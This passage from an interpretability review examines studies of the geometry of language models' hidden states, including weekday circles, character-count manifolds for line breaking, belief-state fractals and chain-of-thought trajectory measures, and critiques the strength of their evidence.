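In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles without looking specifically for days. They used sparse autoencoders to split states into features, grouped the features that pointed in similar directions, and examined the states that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the states reconstructed from some groups formed circles with the days of the week or the months of the year in order.

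They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", covering 49 combinations of day and duration and 144 of month and duration. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the circles but couldn't do the arithmetic. It got 8 and 10 right, while choosing days or months at random would get 7 and 12 on average.

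Engels and colleagues tested whether the other two models use their circles by changing the states at the token for the starting day. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They set the state's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect disappeared in Mistral around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies information about the day to the final token.

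The circle the autoencoder found in Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. Engels and colleagues also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle. They don't show that the models then add by rotating around it, because changing the starting day would change the answer under any correct method of addition. Rotation does offer a good explanation of why a circle would be useful. But Feucht and colleagues (2026), cited in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), conclude that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts and can represent them on a circle without computing with it. A model that worked this way might answer "four days from Friday" by adding 5 and 4 to get 9 and then converting 9 to Tuesday.

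### A ring or seven separate states

Engels and colleagues also found that, in Mistral, adding "very early" to a day moved its state a little towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and report mainly on Llama. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average states of the seven days at layer 2 and moved the state along it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When they moved the state at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes from steering at a late layer, where little computation remains to turn a gradual displacement into a jump.

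They also computed the Jacobian from the layer-2 state to the layer-28 state, which measures how a small displacement in the first changes the second. The effect was smallest around the seven days, in regions that extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. These regions are not necessarily attractors, because a small displacement there could still grow, just less than it would between days.

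Clock times moved the states along the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the state for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the state the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the ring, one that separated "late" from "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

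Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either. The states for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven clusters remained.

Low sensitivity is not yet a well-understood sign that a model recognises a state as normal, as the researchers acknowledge, and part of the pattern arises because there are seven weekday tokens. Still, the curve-fitting program produced the smooth ring between the days, and little in the model's behaviour supports it. This doesn't count against addition by rotation, because adding a whole number of days only ever moves one of the seven points to another.

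### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) gives the most complete account of a computation on manifolds. The study, from Anthropic, explains how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without their lengths and has no image of the page.

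In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", the line will have 46 characters, so the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would have 51, so the model should write a newline first. To decide, the model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the line width to find the space left, and compare that space with the length of the next word.

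Gurnee and colleagues wrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the count alone locates a point on it, but it takes six principal components to capture 95% of the variation.

A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the state's numbers, predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). The counts do not lie along a straight line, however, and a linear probe can be this accurate even when the path is strongly curved.

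Curvature lets the model distinguish many counts without using very large numbers. On a straight line, 150 well-separated points would stretch a long way, and the model's normalisation steps would squeeze them together again. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. The winding also gives some counts that are far apart somewhat similar vectors, a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing".

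The model builds the curve with several attention heads in its first two layers. Each head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the previous newline, at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies close to a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

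At each newline, the model uses a second, similar curve to store the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the current line's character count with this width. The heads' query and key matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full.

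A simplified version shows why one rotation works for every width. Let a count i be a point on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width k a point at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count by another 10°, the match between them is

cos(2k − 2i − 10°) = cos(2(k − i − 5))

with all angles in degrees. The match is best when k − i = 5, that is, when five characters remain, whether the line is 40 or 140 characters wide. Plain numbers would not work, because a head would multiply i by k, and the product simply keeps rising as the line gets longer.

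Before the rotation, the model's vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the rotation, the best-matching pairs have a similarity of almost 1, and the count in these pairs is slightly less than the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

It takes several boundary heads to represent how many characters remain in a line, because a single head's output rises and falls as the line fills up. The first head Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different rotations and respond most strongly at other distances. The heads' outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which each number of remaining characters has its own point.

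To decide whether to start a new line, the model has to determine whether the next word fits on the current one. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary in the model's space can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't, as a diagonal line would on a graph of the two quantities. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real data, it ranked a place where a newline belonged above one where it didn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors arose because the model had predicted a different next word.

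Gurnee and colleagues tested the steps of this account separately by intervening on the model. Removing the part of an early state that encodes the count greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the vectors for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. Replacing the vector for the number of remaining characters also controlled the decision.

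The researchers then used the account to find a new way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had a moderate effect and left a newline as the most likely token. The most disruptive pairs mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

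This is much stronger evidence than finding a low dimension, because the researchers know what each curve encodes and which matrices act on it. But they don't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens. They also describe the choice of the next word only in terms of separate features, not geometry.

Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, also describe the count correctly and reconstruct the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object, and prefer the curve here because it makes the rotation easier to understand. They found the curve only after learning from the features what to look for.

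### States that match an observer's beliefs

Line lengths are fixed facts about a text, but a network may also have to track something uncertain. In artificial tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what probability the network should assign to each possibility.

A machine has two hidden states, A and B, and writes a 1 or a 0 at every step. In state A it writes 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.2. After each symbol, it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols can update the probability b that the machine is in state A. If b starts at 0.5, a 1 raises it to 0.8, and allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 0.74. After a second symbol and the same allowance for a switch, b is 0.835 if the symbol was 1 and 0.433 if it was 0.

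The observer's belief summarises everything in the past symbols that helps to predict future ones. The belief is a point on a line segment if there are two hidden states, or in a triangle if there are three, where each corner represents certainty about the hidden state. For at least some machines, each new symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller part of itself, so the beliefs an observer can reach may form a fractal.

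Engels and colleagues report that Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted, and then confirmed, that a transformer trained on the output of such a machine would represent these probabilities in a fractal structure. This finding is more specific than low dimensionality, because the machine's rules determine the expected shape before anyone examines the network. Engels and colleagues also note that it comes from a toy setting.

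A natural way to look for such a structure is to fit a linear probe, a matrix P and a vector c chosen so that Ph + c is as close as possible to the observer's belief across the recorded states h. If the probe is also accurate on new sequences, the state contains the belief in a form that one matrix multiplication can extract. Two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. If the probe can distinguish such beliefs, the network retains more information than it needs for its next prediction.

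A probe can also succeed by overfitting, though. With states of 768 numbers, it has 769 adjustable numbers for each probability it predicts, so it can usually fit any 769 values exactly. It therefore has to be tested on sequences that weren't used to fit it. A picture of the probe's output isn't independent evidence either, because the researchers fitted the probe to reproduce the fractal, and the output of any accurate probe will look like it.

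Nor does an accurate probe show that the network updates a belief. After two symbols, the belief in the two-state example is exactly

b = 0.5 ± 0.201 ± 0.134

where the first sign is plus if the latest symbol is a 1, and the second is plus if the one before it is. A network that merely stored the last two symbols would pass the test perfectly. For longer sequences the relationship is no longer exactly linear, so a useful comparison is a second probe that sees only the recent symbols. The network's states should do better.

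To show that the network uses the belief, a researcher would have to replace it with another in the state and check that the predictions, including those for symbols several steps ahead, change as probability theory requires. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Sarfati and colleagues (2026) in which changes along belief manifolds in language models systematically altered the models' behaviour.

Their own results suggest that the simple picture doesn't always hold for ordinary text. They gave models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. Most states stayed close to the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre. A mixture of the two days in proportion to their probabilities would instead have put the state halfway between them at an even split. The average distance from the centre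 was 21–27% smaller at an even split than when the sentence specified a single day.

### Parallel directions and a hidden rule

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) make a claim about logical inference. Their task uses four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and one of two hidden rules determines whether the correct response to each word is "left" or "right". The rule switches without warning every 15 to 32 trials, which reverses the correct response to every word.

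Someone who has understood the task can reverse the responses to the other three words after one surprise, before seeing them again, while someone who learns each word separately has to relearn all four after every change. Zeng and Wang therefore look at the first trial with a different word after the surprise, and call a session "inference-present" if accuracy on these trials is significantly above chance.

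The language models read a transcript in which each line gives one trial's word, correct response and reward of $25 or $5, so a single line after a rule change contradicts the old responses. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions on each of eleven open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 16.2% of the sessions counted as inference-present. The percentage was much higher for people, although the human sample excluded the 17 of 58 sessions with overall accuracy below 80%.

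A correct response is good evidence that the model used what it had learned from one word to answer about another, but it doesn't show how. The same two rules keep alternating, so the transcript soon contains examples of both. A model could find an earlier passage that agrees with the surprising line and copy the responses from there, without representing the rule itself.

Zeng and Wang hypothesise that the model represents the rule as a direction that is the same for every word. They average the hidden states for each of eight conditions (two rules × two responses × two rewards) and apply two measures from neuroscience. The *parallelism score* is the average cosine between the displacements that a change of rule causes in different conditions. *Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell the rules apart in some conditions and tested on others.

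An example with two conditions in a plane shows what these measures add to ordinary decoding. Suppose the average states for the two conditions are (0, 0) and (1, 0) under rule 1, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) under rule 2. Changing the rule moves both states by (0, 1), so the parallelism score is 1. A classifier trained to tell the rules apart in the first condition puts its boundary at a height of 0.5, which also separates the rules in the second condition.

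If the last point moves to (2, 0), the displacements become (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are at right angles, so the score is 0. A straight line fitted to all four points can still separate the rules, so decoding alone would not distinguish this arrangement from the previous one. But the classifier trained on the first condition now assigns both states of the second to rule 1, so its accuracy there is 50%.

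For the rule, cross-condition generalisation was higher in inference-present sessions than in the other sessions (0.666 against 0.576), and so was parallelism (0.549 against 0.468). The differences were clearest in the higher layers. The identity of the current word was almost perfectly decodable in both groups of sessions.

Model size could explain part of this difference, because larger models had more inference-present sessions and the rule was also easier to decode from their states. More persuasive evidence comes from within the inference-present sessions, where the geometry, especially the parallelism, was weaker on trials the model got wrong.

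### Did the geometry improve the reasoning?

To test for a causal effect, Zeng and Wang trained the models to have more parallel displacements. Their training loss, GeoStruct, penalised differences in direction between the displacements for a change of rule, and did the same for the response and the reward. It included no text-prediction objective. The share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, a 2.7-fold increase. Accuracy on the first trial with a different word rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

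Accuracy is the better guide to the size of the effect, because the share depends on a cut-off. If a session has 12 such trials, the model must get at least 10 right to be significantly above chance. A model with a true accuracy of 0.45 would do this in about 0.8% of sessions and one with 0.63 in about 12%, a 15-fold increase from the same gain in accuracy. The real sessions varied more than this, but a ratio of shares can still make a moderate improvement look much larger.

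The improvement is real, but the parallel geometry may not have caused it. To calculate the loss, the training program groups the hidden states by the true rule, the correct response and the reward on each trial. It takes these states before the model answers, when the model would still have to infer the rule and the response. The loss can fall only if the states for "left" and "right", and for the two rules, differ in consistent ways. Training may therefore have taught the models which hidden variables matter and how to infer them from the transcript, with the parallel geometry as a by-product of learning the task.

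Zeng and Wang's other training experiment shows that this can happen. They trained the models in the ordinary way to predict responses and rewards in transcripts with different nonsense words. The share of inference-present sessions rose to 76.1% and accuracy on the first trial rose to 0.77. Parallelism also rose, from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training did not directly reward it.

They also applied GeoStruct to different parts of the network. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when they trained the geometry of the higher layers, 17 for the middle layers, and only 5 for the lower layers, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gains therefore probably didn't come simply from further training on the transcripts. They could still have come from the labels rather than the geometry, because the lower layers may not contain enough information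 to determine the rule, in which case training on the labels wouldn't help much there either.

Two control experiments would help, and Zeng and Wang report neither. One would train the models with the same loss but shuffled labels, to test whether parallel directions are useful even when they don't correspond to the task. The other would keep the correct labels and train the models so that the rule and the response can be decoded from the hidden states, without requiring parallel displacements. If accuracy rose just as much in this second experiment, the labels would explain the improvement.

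One could also test the geometry without any training, using a model that already does the task. If the model represents the rule as a single direction, moving its state along that direction should reverse its responses to all four words, including words it has not seen since the last change, while an equally large movement in a random direction should not.

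## The shape of chain-of-thought trajectories

Zeng and Wang compared states from one moment in each trial. Other researchers follow a model's hidden state through a whole chain of thought and ask whether the shape of the path shows how the model reasons.

They build the path from one layer's hidden states, with one state for every token, every tenth token or every reasoning step. (The state for a step comes from a single token or from an average over all its tokens.) A few numbers describe the shape of the resulting sequence h(0), h(1), ..., h(n):

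- *Step size* is the distance between successive states. The step itself, h(t+1) − h(t), is often called the *velocity*.
- *Curvature* at a state is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through that state and its two neighbours. It is zero if the three states lie on a straight line.
- *Directness* is the distance between the first and last states divided by the path length, which is the sum of all the step sizes. A straight path has a directness of 1.
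- *Effective dimension* is the number of principal components that account for a fixed share of the variation along the path, such as 90%. Some researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours instead.

One can calculate these numbers for any sequence of points, including a random one, so they are meaningful only when compared with the same numbers for paths that have no structure.

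### Paths without structure

In a random walk, every step has the same length s and a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, n such steps therefore end about s√n from the start. The path length is ns, so the directness is

s√n / (ns) = 1/√n

This is 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. If a model's state wandered at random, longer answers would look less direct.

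If the states are instead independent random points scattered around an average, any two of them are about equally far apart. The distance from the first state to the last is then about the length of a single step, so the directness is about 1/n.

| Path | Cosine between successive steps | Directness, 100 steps | Directness, 400 steps | Components for 90% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
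| Random walk | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Independent points | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 90 (100 steps) or 360 (400 steps) |

The cosine is −0.5 for independent points because the path keeps doubling back. When one state happens to lie far out in some direction, the next is usually closer to the average.

Real paths seem to be closer to this case than to a random walk. *The Geometry of Thought* reports a cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in law, science, code and mathematics, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper calls this a "universal oscillatory signature" and suggests that attention and feedforward layers drive reasoning in opposing ways. A simpler explanation is that each state keeps a fraction r of the previous state's deviation from the average, and the rest is fresh noise. The cosine is then −(1 − r)/2, which equals −0.4 if r is 0.2. Weakly related successive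 states are therefore enough to produce the measured cosine, and a weak relation is unsurprising in a last layer, which has to predict a different token each time.

Plots can mislead as well. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that principal components turn a random walk into smooth waves. Principal components depend only on the distances between states, and in a high-dimensional random walk the squared distance between two states is close to s² times the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape. The position along the k-th component follows

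cos(πkt/n)

and this component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola. Later components give Lissajous curves, the looping figures that result from plotting one wave against another. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, warns that data can show such waves without anything in the system oscillating. A smooth arc in a plot of a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of an orderly process.

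### Longer answers and the correction for length

Harder problems usually get longer answers, so their paths tend to look less direct even if difficulty affects only their length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured how much this matters. They gave models 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 satisfiability problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. They compared six models trained to write long chains of thought with ordinary chat models from the same families, recording the state at every tenth token in five layers.

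On the programming problems, the reasoning models' paths tended to be less direct when the problem was harder, with a median rank correlation of −0.73. Gjølbye and colleagues then corrected for answer length by fitting a straight line that predicts directness from the logarithm of length, and correlating difficulty with the residuals. The correlation became +0.41, so harder problems tended to have more direct paths than their answer length predicted. For the chat models, the corrected correlation was −0.04. On mathematics, the corrected correlations were +0.05 for the reasoning models and −0.11 for the chat models. On satisfiability, they were +0.26 and +0.24, so reasoning training made little difference there.

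The reliability of the positive correlations depends on how directness is corrected for length. Three random walks with 100, 400 and 1,600 steps have directness values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The best-fitting straight line in the logarithm of length predicts 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021, leaving errors of +0.004, −0.008 and +0.004. After this correction, the longest walk looks more direct than the middle one, although all three are random.

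Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections for length. The first uses 1/√N, where N is the length, and fits a random walk exactly. Its results for directness agreed closely with the original ones (rank correlation 0.96). The second relates the logarithm of directness to the logarithm of length, which fits any power law, including the 1/N of independent points. Its results were unrelated to the original ones (−0.003). The third groups answers of similar length, and its results correlated negatively with the original ones (−0.62). They report that a gap between reasoning models and chat models remained under the original correction and all three alternatives, though its size varied. If states ten tokens apart are nearly independent, as the cosine of −0.4 between neighbouring tokens suggests, the logarithmic correction is the most appropriate of the three formulas, and it does not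 reproduce the original results.

They consider the variability of curvature a more stable measure. In the reasoning models, it was lower on harder programming problems, but the median correlation with difficulty ranged from −0.50 to −0.02, depending on which of the four corrections was used. Measures of dimension also depended on length. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variation had a correlation of +0.65 with difficulty before correction and +0.18 after it.

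So the reversal of the raw result is better established than the size of any remaining effect. The effect on programming problems held up in some other checks. It appeared in all five layers and was about as strong among correct answers alone (+0.40, against −0.11 for the chat models), though much weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10).

The cause of the correlation between difficulty and the path's shape is unknown. Gjølbye and colleagues found a direction in one model's states that a linear probe could use to predict difficulty. Removing that direction from the recorded states hardly changed the correlation, and pushing the state along it during generation had no more effect than pushing in a random direction. They also had three language models label every sentence. In most of the reasoning models, the correlation went together with changes of strategy and expressions of doubt. But a model's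 output becomes part of its input, so these sentences could themselves shape the path.

### Does logic control the path?

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that logical statements act as "local controllers" of the path's velocity. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 30 patterns of deduction, each with 8 to 16 steps, and to express every pattern in 20 topics and four languages. They ran these texts through six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the last layer's hidden states over each step. They then compared pairs of the resulting paths that shared a pattern of deduction, a topic or a language.

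For Qwen3 0.6B, the average similarities were:

| Texts share | States (cosine) | Velocities (cosine) | Curvatures (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The states mostly reflect the language, while velocity and curvature are most similar when the logic is the same. The figures for the other five models were nearly the same.

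Subtraction explains part of this pattern. Each text keeps the same language and topic throughout. If each state is the sum of a part for the language, a part for the topic and a part for the current step, subtracting one state from the next removes the first two parts. Similarity due to language must then drop, whatever the model has learned about logic. The velocities contain only what changes from step to step, and the logical pattern is one of the few changing things the texts share.

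Two texts built on the same pattern probably also have conditional sentences, conclusions and repeated clauses in the same places, and their sentences may have similar relative lengths. Sentence length alone could affect the measurements, because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. The states for short sentences would then lie farther from the average state, with longer steps to and from them. Curvature would change too, since doubling the size of a triangle halves the curvature of the circle through its corners.

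Zhou and colleagues also shuffled the order of the steps for one model. Between texts with the same logic, the similarity of velocities fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and that of curvatures from 0.53 to 0.02, while the similarity of states hardly changed. So sentences on these topics would not give the same result in any order. But shuffling also stops the texts from matching in the type and length of sentence at each step. If the steps in two texts have 8, 20, 9 and 15 words, the changes in length are +12, −11 and +6 in both. Shuffling each text differently removes this match, which could lower the similarity even if the model had not detected that the deduction no longer worked.

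A closer test would keep the connectives, sentence lengths and order, and change only the proposition in the conclusion, to make some arguments invalid. An untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the similarity comes from averaging and attention alone. Agreement among six trained models can't show this, because they all share these operations. One could also apply the same measures to a plain list of each sentence's length and connectives.

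It is hard to test whether the recorded states lie on a smooth curve, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite sequence of distinct points. The models also only read these deductions. They did not write them or have to reach a conclusion, and Zhou and colleagues say that they therefore cannot relate the geometry to accuracy. Their results show that changes in the state track something shared by texts with the same logical pattern. Calling this "control" would require evidence about how the model gets from the premises to a conclusion of its own.

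### Predicting a correct answer and explaining it

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps. They recorded the model's internal state just before each "Step" label and just before the final-answer marker. In the deeper layers, linear classifiers could distinguish the states of one step from those of all the others with more than 90% accuracy. They could do this even in the version without instruction tuning.

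Numbered labels make this result easy to get, so Sun and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that didn't specify a format. The classifiers trained on numbered steps were still 83% to 93% accurate in their best layers. They did about as well on answers without "Step" labels, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels reached only 59%. The regions therefore don't depend on the labels' exact wording. They may still depend on position, since a fifth paragraph normally has more text before it than a second one. Training a classifier only on the number of tokens written so far would show how much of the separation position explains.

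The states also contain information about whether the answer will be right. Correct and incorrect paths were alike early in the solution, with an average distance from the first recorded state to the second of 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. They differed more at the end, where the distance from the final step to the answer marker averaged 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

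Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a solution was correct and measured the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used the model's states at the end of the solution reached 0.87 at the best layer, or 0.85 on average over three repetitions. Classifiers that used only the number of steps reached 0.65, and those that used features of the model's output probabilities reached 0.77. The AUC was still 0.85 when they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions, so length explains little of the classifiers' accuracy.

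Most of this information is in one state rather than in the path. A predictor using only the state just before the answer marker had an average AUC of 0.81 across layers, and adding the movement from the last step raised it to 0.83. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on the path to the final state as well as the state itself, but a gain of 0.02 is weak support for that. The predictor also transferred poorly. Its AUC was 0.73 on harder mathematics problems, 0.64 on questions from many subjects, and 0.60 on the original problems when the model could choose its own format. The last figure suggests that the predictor had learned a good deal about what wrong answers look like in one format.

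Even a perfect predictor might not explain the errors. By the time the model reaches the answer marker, it has usually written out the whole calculation. Suppose it multiplied wrongly in step 2 and continued consistently from there. Its last state might show that the result looks implausible, but the mistake occurred earlier, in a part of the path where Sun and colleagues found no difference between right and wrong solutions. A classifier that read only the written solution might do just as well, and comparing the two would show what the hidden states add.

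Interventions provide some evidence beyond prediction. When the classifier predicted a wrong answer, Sun and colleagues made the model write another step. The extra step corrected 26 of the 90 incorrect solutions that the classifier had flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy over the whole test by 0.9 percentage points. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The prediction was therefore useful for deciding when to intervene, though the corrections came from giving the model another chance.

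They also averaged the states of correct solutions at each step to obtain an "ideal trajectory". If a new solution strayed too far from it, they pushed the state back towards the average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The push might correct the reasoning, or it might bring an unusual state back into a range that the later layers handle well. Pushing states towards the average of all solutions, right and wrong, would help distinguish these explanations.

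### Compact paths and larger models

Ma and colleagues' claim that reasoning emerges from constrained manifolds rests on comparisons between models. Since low dimension alone did not predict performance, they combined three quantities into a score for "reasoning health":

H = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim)

D_world is the intrinsic dimension of the model's stored vocabulary vectors, and D_stim is that of its paths. V, the "information volume", is

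V = ½ log det(I + (d/T) ZZᵀ)

Here T is the number of states in the path, d is the number of entries in each state, and Z contains the states with their average subtracted. V is large if the states spread widely in many directions. Ma and colleagues found that the score ranked models in nearly the same order as several reasoning benchmarks did, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for each benchmark. They calculated the score without using answers or accuracy figures.

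But V also grows with the length of the text, even when the states are random noise. If each state consists of 4,096 independent random numbers with variance 1, V is about 600 for a path of 100 tokens and about 2,100 for one of 400. V also rises with the model's width and the scale of its states. Larger models are usually wider and do better on benchmarks, and models trained to reason usually write more. A ranking by parameter count or average answer length might therefore agree with the benchmarks almost as well as a ranking by V. The models all had the same limit of 15,000 tokens, but their answers could still differ in length.

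As controls, Ma and colleagues cut paths short, replaced the questions with prompts that required little thought, and shuffled the order of the tokens within each path. They report that none of these controls reproduced the stable, compact manifolds, but they give no figures. The figures matter for the shortened paths, which are a relevant test of length. The shuffle as described cannot test anything, because both measures ignore order, and rearranging the same states changes neither the distances between them nor the sum ZZᵀ. Ma and colleagues describe the score as correlational.

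*The Geometry of Thought* examines how the paths change as models get larger, comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B on more than 25,000 chains of thought. In legal problems, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It barely changed in science, from 237 to 235, and stayed at 501 in mathematics. The states for code formed more distinct clusters in the larger model. The paper concludes that legal reasoning "crystallises" with scale while scientific and mathematical reasoning remain "liquid".

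A dimension of 501 appears three times, across two subjects and two models of different widths, which would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the measured value. A limit on the number of states or components in the analysis would explain the repetition, and the true dimensions could then differ. The two models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them. If the larger model's legal answers were shorter or more uniform, the dimension could fall without any change in how the model handled the law. Length alone can have a large effect, since 400 independent points need about four times as many components as 100.

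The paper also finds that legal paths became more alike in their overall direction from the first state to the last. Their average cosine with the mean direction rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Because this measure uses only the two ends of each path, it will be high if all the prompts end the same way and all the answers close with the same few words, whatever happens in between.

A further experiment tested whether the middle of the path is needed. A separate network received the first state and the first step of each legal path and predicted the last state. A trained decoder then recovered the right answer from this prediction in 63.6% of new cases, ten percentage points above the baselines. So the beginning of the path contains some information about the answer. But this result would also be expected if the model or the decoder could often guess the category of a legal question from its wording.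 The experiment shows how predictable the end point is, but not what the intermediate text contributes.

### Intermediate results that separate when needed

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) study reasoning tasks where they know what the model has to work out at each moment. In the main task, the model evaluates nested logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" means that exactly one side is true. Each operation is a node in a tree, and the model works through the nodes in a fixed order, writing down every result. Ministral 3 8B got 99% of the final answers right this way, and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

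In this study, a "manifold" is the set of states for all the expressions in which a particular node has the same value. It need not be a smooth surface. Chun and colleagues took 256 expressions, stopped at the same point in each solution, and grouped the states by whether the node was true or false. They then calculated N\*, roughly the smallest number of dimensions the states can be randomly projected into while a flat boundary still separates the two groups. The *capacity* is 2/N\*. For random labels on 256 widely scattered states, N\* is about 128, so the capacity is about 0.016. Capacity is higher when the groups are easier to separate.

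A node's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote its result and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, less steeply, when the model used that result to evaluate the next node up. Between the two rises, while the model worked on the next two nodes, a trained linear probe could still recover the value with more than 90% accuracy. Chun and colleagues therefore distinguish information that is merely retrievable from information that is ready for use.

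The first rise is almost inevitable, because a model about to write "True" or "False" must have different states for the two words. The second rise is more informative, but it could have a similar cause, since the model normally copies the earlier values into the line where it combines them. To test this, Chun and colleagues had the model write a row of asterisks in place of that line. The capacity of the earlier nodes still rose. It also rose when they hid the corresponding lines in a second task, in which the model checked a description of an applicant against several criteria.

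These comparisons address several problems that affect other trajectory studies. Aligning the solutions at the same point in the same format keeps the position and most of the wording constant. The analysis groups states by a value whose role in the task is known. The basic pattern of rise and fall also appeared in other models, including in a version of the applicant task in which the model wrote freely. Answer length cannot easily explain why one node's value becomes separable just when it is required for the next calculation.

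The asterisks leave the earlier results visible in the text above, so the model can still fetch them with attention. Nodes that received more attention also had a higher capacity at that moment, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation is compatible with the model looking up the two values it needs and combining them, but also with it looking them up and obtaining the result in some other way.

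One could test whether the model uses an earlier value to compute the result by replacing that value in the state when it becomes separable, without changing the text. Changing A should always reverse the result of "A xor B", but should reverse "A and B" only if B is true and "A or B" only if B is false. A change that merely made the model more likely to write "True" would not follow this pattern.

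## From a geometric description to a claim about inference

A plot of a model's trajectories supports much less than an experiment in which a changed value reverses exactly the answers that logic says it should. Several claims lie between the two, and papers on attractors and manifolds often move from one to the next without new evidence. In order of how much they say about inference, the claims are:

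1. The description fits the recorded states.
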